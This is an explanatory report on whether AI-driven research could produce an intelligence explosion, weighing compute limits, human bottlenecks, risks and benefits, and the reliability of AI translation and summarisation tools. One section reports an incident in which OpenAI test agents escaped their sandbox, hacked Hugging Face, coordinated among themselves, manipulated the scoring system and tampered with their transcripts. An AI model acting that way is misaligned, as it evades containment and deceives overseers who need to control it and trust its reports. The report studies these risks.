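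Both results are uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that each year every company spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio taken from a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. Because the ratio is fixed, their method treats the number of large experiments as constant, and they warn that the second result "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed much.

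The ratio may not have been right even for OpenAI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

Ho and Whitfill also consider a middle case, in which extra labour always helps, but less so when compute stays fixed. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input. That leaves labour with a weight of one third, so they cut every estimate of r by two-thirds. Even the figure of 1.9 for language models falls to about 0.6. With GovAI's averages, labour would need a weight of at least 72% for the loop to accelerate, but Cotra's calculation in the previous section gave it 50%. GovAI's finding that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion therefore holds only if the compute problem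 is set aside.

GovAI points out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If AI researchers got better at such predictions, they would need fewer large experiments.

The other reply is that any cap on the pace may be high. Tom Davidson of Forethought makes this argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Under one formula in which compute does cap the pace, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. That would easily meet GovAI's definition of an intelligence explosion, even though progress would not accelerate without limit. These models also assume a fixed stock of chips, which is a deliberate simplification because companies keep buying more.

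### The tasks left to people

The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and both their part and the AI's were essential, research could go at most ten times as fast even if AI did its part instantly, because the human part would take as long as ever. Adding more copies of the AI wouldn't raise this limit. It would rise only if AI learned to do some of the remaining tasks. If people's share fell to a hundredth, research could go up to a hundred times as fast.

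*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this distinction. In its model, better technology both increases the AI research a company gets from each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, a loop that only increased research per unit of compute would eventually stall on the tasks that still needed people. The paper deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it doesn't show whether a loop that got past the human bottleneck would then be limited by compute.

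It is unclear how fast the human share of the work is shrinking. GovAI cites theoretical work in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes such bottlenecks, but says there is no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard. The tests in which agents had to come up with their own research ideas suggest that one of these tasks may be knowing when to abandon a bad approach.

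Cunningham and colleagues expect progress in spurts because AI will help with some parts of model development more than others. Suppose a company spends half its training compute on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for the first process, the company's total would only halve. Some improvements also have a limit. If a piece of code already uses half of what a chip can do, optimizing it can at most double its speed. Such gains could rapidly accelerate a company's progress for several months before it slows down again.

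The acceleration might also stay narrow, because AI systems improve fastest at work that a computer can check, such as improving algorithms. According to GovAI, an AI agent can get training data quickly by testing changes to a training program, but in biology it may have to wait for slow, noisy and expensive experiments. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that AI research uses, so it could run for some time while AI's effect on medicine or the wider economy grew much more slowly.

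### Waiting for training runs

In the r = 1.5 column of the table, the tenth doubling takes two weeks, but training a frontier model can take three months or more. If that doubling required a newly trained model, it could not happen in two weeks.

Ord's theory of this problem centres on the generation time, which is how long it takes to go round the feedback loop once. In most models, improvements feed back continuously, with no wait. Ord shows that when there is a wait, progress can reach infinity in finite time only if the wait shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the wait has a fixed minimum, a company can complete only a limited number of rounds in a year, and each round adds a finite amount.

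An old example shows how much the speed-up depends on each improvement taking less time than the last. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, imagined AI systems taking over the job of making computers faster. If computers double in speed in two years, the AI researchers then run on machines that are twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Computer speed would become infinite after four years. But chip factories would have to produce each new generation in half the time of the last, and soon in minutes.

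Generation times vary enormously. By Ord's account, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and developing a better method for the main stage of training takes months. An agent can rewrite its scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, in seconds. Ord doubts that the fast loops would get far alone, because an agent that improved only its scaffold would soon run out of things to improve. Developers can shorten the slow loops by continuing to improve a model after its main training, or by finding training methods that reach the same ability sooner.

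A minimum generation time would limit the speed-up without preventing it. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while automation shortened the loop, then continue at a steady but much faster rate once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off. Ord thinks this would still be dangerous, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

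### Measuring the whole loop

Since several brakes act at once, Cunningham and colleagues try to measure their combined effect. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour, compute and everything else from outside stayed fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the same quantity as r;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
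- how much more capable AI becomes when software gets more efficient.

They set r at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and use data on compute and scores to estimate the third quantity at about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%.

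Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since its coding agent came out in early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated, which would make the true figure lower. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

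This "not yet" could easily be wrong. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and if the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17%. The threshold also depends on r, and at Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, 1.9, it drops to about 8%, just below the 9% estimate. The two papers also aren't fully independent, since Parker Whitfill is an author of both.

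Company spending provides another check. Cunningham and colleagues derive a formula that links the second quantity to the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI researchers. With their r of about 1 and their most favourable estimate of what extra capability is worth, that share would have to reach about half. They found no published data on it. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, but that share could still be small if it started out tiny.

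In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) arrives at a similar threshold with a different approach. The model has a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use to judge whether an outbreak will grow. It equals how strongly better AI raises research productivity, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment to reach the next system, and divided by how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if this number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1.

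In the basic version of this model, a bigger research budget makes progress faster but leaves the reproduction number unchanged. A company could therefore improve its models very quickly without any self-amplification. It could also cross the threshold without anyone noticing, because the extra growth is small at first. METR measured a doubling of Anthropic's pace, but that doesn't show whether the company has crossed the threshold.

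Burtsev also shows that several companies can together be above the threshold even when each is below it alone. If one company's advance improves its rivals' tools, and their advances then help the first company, the gains can build on each other. Estimates made for one company at a time would miss this effect.

In Burtsev's scenarios, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years with no feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback. The scenarios can't be used to predict dates, because the values behind them are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the strength of the feedback, and the 72-year figure depends on where Burtsev chose to place the two milestones.

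### Where the models disagree

One disagreement is over whether revenue can make AI progress self-sustaining. In an extended version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues let better AI earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn improve the AI. This loop can sustain an acceleration even if software research alone could not. In Burtsev's basic model, extra resources change only the speed of progress. If a company's progress accelerated because its sales paid for ever more chips, it would count as self-sustaining in the first model but only as fast in Burtsev's. The revenue loop is also slower than one that runs through software research alone, because someone has to build the chips and data centres.

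Researchers also disagree about how much measurement can show. Cunningham and colleagues call tracking their combined quantity "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur. Ord argues that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because they may rise or fall later. Small differences near the threshold lead to completely different outcomes, and measurements of AI ability are too noisy to detect them.

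They are partly answering different questions. Ord mainly asks where the process ends, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it is speeding itself up now, and accept that it may later stop. For a government deciding whether to intervene this year, the current state of the process is more useful to know and easier to measure.

A few companies hold much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how much compute went into models released since 2024. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times. Burtsev's model would also require measurements of how much of each improvement reaches the next system and how much leaks to competitors.

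Experiments could show more directly how much limited compute would slow AI progress. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also want to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments, and limited compute would slow them less. But a test at the largest scale costs as much as training a frontier model, so only a few organisations could run one.

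Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting much more cheaply, by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, a chip shortage is unlikely to stop the feedback loop soon.

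## What could faster AI-driven research bring, good and bad?

Faster AI research could bring medical treatments and other technologies years earlier than expected. It could also bring dangerous abilities before governments, companies and hospitals are ready for them. GovAI, in work co-written by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, argues that an intelligence explosion would leave society less time to adapt, weaken human oversight of AI, and free whoever controlled the best systems from the usual checks on power. Each of these arguments has a serious reply. A more general worry about AI in science is that scientists who use it publish more papers without a matching increase in knowledge.

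### Threats that arrive faster than defences

Whatever the pace of progress, AI could help people carry out biological and cyber attacks or put many people out of work. GovAI is concerned that an intelligence explosion would make these problems arrive sooner and leave less time to deal with them. Governments would also have less time to agree among themselves to slow or give up a particular technology.

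AI would speed up defences too, and GovAI thinks they might keep pace in mostly digital areas. An AI system that finds security flaws in software can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so both could work as fast as the AI allows. Even in these areas, defenders may be slower, for example because an organisation has to test and approve a repair before installing it.

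In biology, AI could help attackers more than defenders. It could help design both a virus and a vaccine against it, but a virus spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. AI can speed up design much more than it can speed up those steps.

Faster AI-driven design could speed up the response to each outbreak but still leave defenders behind, because attackers could create more threats. Suppose, for illustration, that designing either a virus or a vaccine takes a year, and making and distributing the vaccine takes another year. If AI made design ten times as fast, each design would take about five weeks. The vaccine would reach people about 57 weeks after work on it began, instead of two years. But an attacker could produce a new virus every five weeks instead of every year, while factories and clinics worked no faster than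 before.

GovAI warns that the mismatch could get worse if models become highly capable in biology before adequate safeguards against misuse are in place.

Society might also have more time than this argument suggests. AI could become superhuman in a few areas, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it becomes superhuman in general, and the results in mathematics so far fit that pattern. Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because somebody still has to run experiments, build supply chains for unusual materials and comply with regulations. But those delays would slow cures as well as weapons, and in the example above they mainly slow the vaccine.

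### Whether people could still oversee the research

GovAI argues that as people do less AI research themselves, they could lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Reviewers at AI companies can already approve an agent's work without understanding it. After a few years of only reviewing, they might no longer be able to do the work themselves. A company could use AI to monitor other AI, but GovAI says that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably and that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee.

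AI research carries a special danger because a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could interfere with how its successors are built. If a drug-discovery system makes a mistake, it produces a bad drug candidate, which a clinical trial may catch. But an AI system that does AI research could pass its faults on to the system that does the next round of research, and it might also have written the tests that should have revealed them.

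AI can also do safety research. GovAI cites a case in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. If safety research sped up as much as other research, oversight might keep pace with the systems it covers.

How much AI could help with safety research depends on whether people can check the results much more easily than they can produce them. AI agents have done best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but a computer can't easily check whether a model will behave well in untested situations. People would also be relying on safety research done by systems that might not be trustworthy themselves. AI could still help a good deal with well-defined parts of the problem, such as searching for inputs that make a model misbehave.

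### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, this happened during evaluations of hacking ability on models with reduced safeguards. A highly capable model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

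OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR had much less freedom in its later report on Anthropic.

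About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to communicate, and 700 of them later joined the attack, according to a Spanish-language summary, FIE UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were trying to do well on the test, but after finding the answers, they also studied and tried to manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them cheating, Cotra explained in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage and try to swap it. GovAI adds that the agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

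The investigation itself suggests how hard it can be to oversee AI agents. Reading 70,000 messages and files at one a minute would take one person about seven months of full-time work. The investigators had six days, and also had to examine 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. They therefore relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators don't believe this agent deceived them but can't confirm it.

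Axios also reports that OpenAI's teams had seen agents take unexpected actions and break out of test environments as early as May. OpenAI evidently didn't respond with changes that prevented the July attack. After the attack, the company paused some of its AI training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

The agents were taking a hacking test, not designing or training a new model, so this wasn't a case of automated AI research going wrong. Because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, we also can't infer from the incident how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. The investigators focused on one week, 7 to 13 July, and the underlying cause is still unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks independent researchers should answer, such as whether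 particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The incident is still relevant to research automation because AI research agents often work towards a score too. Suppose a company tells thousands of agents to improve a model's results on a benchmark. An agent could raise the score by improving the model or by interfering with the measurement. If nobody noticed the interference, the company might build its next model on a false result. The overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test were a much milder version of this problem.

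Cotra considers relying only on more secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and may still try to get out. Faster progress makes containing them harder. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, the company's security staff have half as long to prepare for each improvement.

### A lead that nobody can check

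Governments, companies and courts can restrain one another today partly because none of them is vastly more capable than the rest. GovAI argues that an intelligence explosion could change that. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. A rival that expected this might threaten or attack first.

The same could happen within a country. People with privileged or secret access to the most capable systems could use them to influence key decision-makers. Over a longer period, a government that automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation, so officials would be less able to check its power by refusing unlawful orders.

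If AI capabilities spread quickly, no company or state may stay far enough ahead for its lead to matter, but a lead of the same length matters more when AI is improving faster. GovAI cites a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed ones. If AI improved at ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would represent as much progress as 40 months do now. Rivals might also catch up more slowly if the leader stopped releasing its best models and used them only internally.

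Spreading capabilities to preserve checks on power also makes it harder to keep them from attackers. If every government and company can run a model, a terrorist group probably can too. This matters less for abilities that mainly help defenders, and GovAI notes that progress on these could even make the world more stable. For abilities that help attackers more, such as designing viruses, a policy that reduced one danger could increase the other.

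This argument rests mostly on reasoning about how institutions work and on the assumption that one actor could pull far ahead. GovAI has no incident comparable to the Hugging Face attack to support it.

### What delay would cost

GovAI also thinks an intelligence explosion could bring benefits years or decades sooner than AI progress at its current pace would. Its examples are medical cures and highly scalable manufacturing that builds things atom by atom. If governments slowed AI research, anyone who would have benefited in the meantime would lose out. Two early-stage results from autumn 2026 show the kind of progress at stake.

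In October, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system decides what to ask about a patient's history, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results come in. The researchers tested it on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on cases from American emergency departments. The scores are in a Korean report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026).

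| Share of cases diagnosed correctly | AI system | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very difficult journal cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and the internet, 22% without |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

Nobody has shown that the emergency result would carry over to real hospitals. If it did, 33 more patients in every hundred would get the right diagnosis. The study was a simulation and did not establish what happened to patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). 박 also cites TechCrunch's objection that the doctors in the comparison were general physicians, whereas a hospital would send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The researchers plan to test whether the system can help prioritise patients in the emergency waiting room of a Boston hospital. A limit on building better AI wouldn't have to delay that test, because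 the system already exists.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models had designed proteins that bound to five targets in laboratory tests. Many drugs work by binding to a protein in the body, so this is a useful early step. Of 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares this with the 19% originally reported by the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from separate experiments. GPT-6.2 also had help from specialised models, which supplied the proteins' sequences and chose which candidates to test.

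A second set of experiments started from existing molecules and had higher success rates. When OpenAI's models redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, 128 of 182 new versions bound to their targets. For five antibodies used as treatments, 179 of 272 fragments could still bind. A protein that binds isn't necessarily safe or effective as a medicine, and finding out whether it is takes trials that AI can't shorten nearly as much.

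These results also suggest how a limit on AI research could slow medicine. On a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a required feature, RFdiffusion succeeded with 27.8% of its designs, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse, and OpenAI's latest internal model reached 43.7%. No laboratory has yet confirmed the improvement, but if one does, medical researchers will have benefited from work on a general-purpose model. A government that exempted medical research from a limit on AI development could still lose some of these gains, because the limit would slow work on the general-purpose models that medical researchers use.

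Whether a delay is justified depends partly on whether the harm from delaying, or from going ahead, could be reversed. A cure that arrives two years late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, but not those who died waiting. Permanently losing control of AI would affect everyone, but nobody knows how likely that is. The case for a short delay is therefore stronger if people would use the time to solve a specific safety problem than if they would face the same uncertainty at the end of it.

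### More papers and a narrower science

Scientists can publish more without learning proportionally more. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study accepted by *Nature*, looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers used a language model to classify the papers by their titles and abstracts, and identified about 311,000, or 0.75%, as using AI.

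Scientists who used AI published on average 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. One possible reason is that scientists who were already more successful took up AI first. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish that AI use caused it.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to place every paper on a map, with papers on similar subjects close together. Typical batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of the map than batches of other papers. The difference was small, but it appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The main explanation they found was that scientists used AI more on topics that already had plenty of data. A topic's funding made almost no difference.

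Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around a popular result without engaging with each other's work. Some papers that didn't cite each other were extremely close together on the map, which suggests that researchers unknowingly duplicated work. Overlap has some value, since a second team can confirm or extend the first team's findings.

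The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it would have without AI. The extra papers that AI users write could make up for their narrower focus. Most of the period studied came before chatbots, and the results since 2023 are preliminary.

The study gives even less reason to restrict literature tools. A chemist who translated fifty papers with a chatbot but didn't mention AI in the title or abstract would probably count as a non-user. Wider access to papers in other languages might broaden the range of topics researchers study, but this study couldn't detect that.

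The extra output also has to be checked, and agents make this more urgent. About 400 of the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October still need a mathematician to read them because no computer can check them. GovAI notes that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so readers can't assume that a well-written paper describes what the system did. In fields without computer-checkable proofs, people may be able to generate results much faster than anyone can find the wrong ones.

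### Fewer places for beginners

Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, meaning people who had not yet led a project, compared with 2.89 in other teams. That is 31% fewer, while the number of established scientists was only 11% lower. Teams may have hired fewer juniors because AI did some of their work, or the projects best suited to AI may have needed fewer people anyway.

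Juniors who used AI were less likely to leave academia and took an expected 7.33 years to become project leaders, compared with 8.70 years for other juniors. AI may therefore reduce the number of places for juniors but help those who get one.

Faster AI-driven research could also change what beginners learn. Hao and colleagues found that junior scientists mostly do technical work, such as running experiments and analysing data, and take on more of the thinking as they gain experience. AI agents are taking over much of this work. Juniors might benefit by moving on to ideas sooner, but they might miss the practice from which scientists learn when to distrust a result. The study can't show whether people who become leaders earlier have equally good judgment.

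In AI research, poorer training would add to the oversight problem. Many of today's junior researchers will have to review the work of much more capable agents in ten years. If companies stop giving them experiments to run, fewer people may be able to recognise a bad experiment.

### If AI stopped improving

If frontier developers stopped improving their models tomorrow but everyone kept the existing ones, the effects on scientific papers and careers would continue almost unchanged. These effects appeared in fields that use AI rather than develop it, and with methods far weaker than today's. A limit on AI companies would do less to address them than universities and funders could, for example by funding research on topics with little data or by protecting training places.

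Some biological threat would also remain. People could still use existing models for dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm, and literature tools could still make a dangerous paper easier to follow. But no stronger models would arrive, so vaccine makers and regulators would have time to catch up with the current ones.

Companies would still have to oversee their agents, because an agent that can break out of a test environment is dangerous whether it is designing a protein or training a model. The danger most specific to AI research, that a faulty system could corrupt its successors, would disappear because there would be no successors.

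A leading company or state would gradually lose its advantage as others caught up, unless it had already used that advantage to secure its position. A government could still use existing systems to replace officials who might refuse an order, so a limit on AI research would not remove the need for rules on how governments use AI.

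## How well do AI tools translate and analyse papers, and what can go wrong?

If a limit on AI research also took away literature tools, scientists who read English as a second language would probably lose the most. Current tools translate papers between widely used languages well enough for a reader to follow the findings. They are worse at searching and summarising, because their searches miss papers they cannot access and their summaries often overstate the evidence.

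### What it costs to work in English

About 98% of peer-reviewed papers are in English, according to figures that Kleidermacher and Zou cite, but only around 7% of people speak it as their first language. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities to measure the burden on non-native speakers.

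Among scientists who had published only one paper in English, those from countries with moderate English proficiency, such as Spain, took a median of 47% longer than native speakers to read a paper in English. Those from countries with low proficiency, such as Japan, took 91% longer. For a doctoral student, this could add up to 19 extra working days a year. Writing a first draft took the moderate-proficiency group 51% longer and the low-proficiency group 30% longer.

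More than a third of each group had had a paper rejected because of their English, compared with 14% of native speakers. Across the survey, about 43% of non-native speakers said that journals often or always asked them to improve their English during revision, compared with 3% of native speakers.

The times are the participants' own estimates. However, non-native speakers thought they would read the same paper faster in their first language than native speakers thought they would in English, so slow reading in general doesn't explain the gap. The survey may understate the problem, because it included only people who had published in English. The extra writing time disappeared later in people's careers, but many experienced scientists still read English more slowly, so translation could help them too.

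### Translating a whole paper

Kleidermacher and Zou used OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate papers into 28 languages in a study that appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They gave the model about five paragraphs at a time, along with the full original for context. The model worked directly on the tagged files that journals use to lay out articles, so a publisher could put the result straight onto its website. Only one of 348 translations had a structural error.

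GPT-4o also wrote and took the comprehension quiz that measured accuracy. Each paper had 50 multiple-choice questions, which the model translated and then answered in a separate session. To stop the model answering from memory, the researchers used only papers on which it scored zero without seeing the text. The quiz covered six papers, on subjects from archaeology to quantum optics.

The model's average score on the translated papers was 95.9%, ranging from 91.7% for Tamil to 98.0% for Swedish. It scored 97.3% on the English originals, 1.4 percentage points higher. When the researchers left the questions in English, the average for the translated papers rose to 97.2%, which suggests that much of the loss came from translating the questions rather than the papers. One question had no correct answer among its options, so the model got it wrong in every language, including English.

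The test can miss errors because GPT-4o wrote the translations, the questions and the answers. If it made the same error about a passage in both the translation and the answer key, the two would agree and the test wouldn't catch it. The test also can't detect mistakes in passages that none of the 50 questions covers.

A model may also understand wording that would confuse a human specialist. GPT-4o translated the optics term "edge coupling" into French as *couplage par bord*, but French specialists more often write *couplage par la tranche*. A model that knows the English term could easily work out the odd French phrase and still get full marks on the quiz. Google Translate scored 95.8% on the same papers, so either the two systems are about equally good or the quiz is too coarse to tell them apart.

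The researchers also asked 15 scientists to read translations of their own papers into their native languages. Fourteen found few or no problems in how the translation conveyed the original information, and 13 thought that other scientists would understand the key ideas. But 13 found the text unnatural or disliked how it handled technical vocabulary.

Five of the 15 complained about "overtranslated" terms, which specialists would normally leave in English. For example, Spanish-speaking physicists often use the English word "gap" for an energy gap, but the model wrote *brecha*, which means a breach. Kleidermacher and Zou then gave the model an example translation that kept such terms in English. Three of the five authors who compared the results preferred the new version, and two preferred the full translation. One suggested printing the English term in brackets after the translated one, which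 would also help readers check the translation.

An author already knows what the paper is supposed to mean and may miss a mistake that would mislead someone else. In a stronger test, specialists who had never seen the original would answer questions that other people had written about the paper.

Results outside science also suggest that AI translates major languages well. Leslie (2025) reports in *AI's Talent for Translation Lowers Language Barriers* that AI systems did at least as well as people in seven of 11 tasks at an annual translation competition in November 2024. But they produce fluent text in only a small minority of the world's 7,000 languages, so they are least useful to some of the scientists who have the fewest alternatives.

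A journal could translate each paper once and ask the author to check the translation, instead of leaving readers to translate the paper themselves. Castilho, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAIL*, plan to build a prototype translation tool into Open Journal Systems, the most widely used open-source software for publishing journals. They also plan to produce datasets for testing translations and guidance on using them. *CRITICS* (Agerri, Aldabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project that would translate scientific material for university students.

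In *AI-mediated translation presents two possible futures for academic publishing*, Amano, Bowker and Burton-Jones (2025) propose letting scientists publish in any language, with editors, reviewers and readers relying on AI translation. They argue that if English remained the only language of publication, the costs and errors of translation would fall entirely on people who aren't fluent in it. They accept that readers might neglect or misjudge papers in unfamiliar languages.

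### Finding the right papers

To judge a search tool, a researcher has to know what it should have found. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Researchers had already collected and classified these articles by hand for a review published in 2025.

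Five AI tools searched for the articles. The best found 42, and all five together found 57. Much of the problem was lack of access. When the researchers logged in through their university library, OpenAI's Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79 instead of 15.

Some barriers had nothing to do with payment. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free to read after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. One journal's older articles were available only as scanned images, so searches couldn't match their text. The tools found 78% of articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A reader without a library login might therefore get a list that looked complete but left out much of the older work.

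None of the tools invented an article in these searches. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test in cardiology, also found no invented references when tools supplied up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten of its references (17%), all of them after the eleventh place in a list.

### Reading and summarising them

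Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave all 102 articles to three tools and asked each to build a database of what they contained. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched the original, while Google's NotebookLM changed the wording of seven of its 101. All three tools correctly identified the 18 articles that discussed the Spanish plume in some depth. But they also put between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that only mentioned it in passing in that group, which would make the topic look much better studied than it is.

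The tools then wrote summaries of the whole literature. Two storm experts rated these without knowing which tool had written each one, and found them largely accurate but short on insight. All three tools also exaggerated how much researchers agreed. One described an "absolute consensus", although it had been instructed not to call anything a consensus unless the articles showed it. The instructions may partly explain the lack of insight, because they penalised unsupported statements heavily and offered no reward for good interpretation.

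Overstatement also appears in summaries of single papers. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that dropped a quantity, changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, "the drug reduced pain in 60% of the patients we tested" might become "the drug reduces pain".

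Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts and 46 of DeepSeek's. When the researchers explicitly asked for accuracy, the number rose to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries by experts at a medical digest.

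This is a strict standard, since a change of tense can be harmless and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were true. The models also date from early 2025 or before. *Generics in science communication (2026)* offers a possible explanation. It found that models rated sweeping statements about scientific results more favourably than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting science, while the people in the study disliked them.

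Models do better at listing a single paper's contributions. In *SciZoom (2026)*, two specialists checked 223 AI-written contribution statements against 50 machine-learning papers. They judged 91.7% fully supported and none wholly unsupported. This task may be easier because authors usually say plainly what they think they have contributed.

Reports that draw on many sources are harder. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how often such reports reach conclusions stronger than their sources allow. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for exceptions and contrary results. An AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. The table gives the results for one of the four sets of questions.

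| System | Conclusions materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The scores depend on AI judgment, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences between systems are large enough that a reader's choice of tool matters a great deal. Reading full documents also seems to help. Singha Roy and colleagues found that it can reduce overstatement, and Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

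### Citations that don't support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about any citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. A working link shows only that the source exists.

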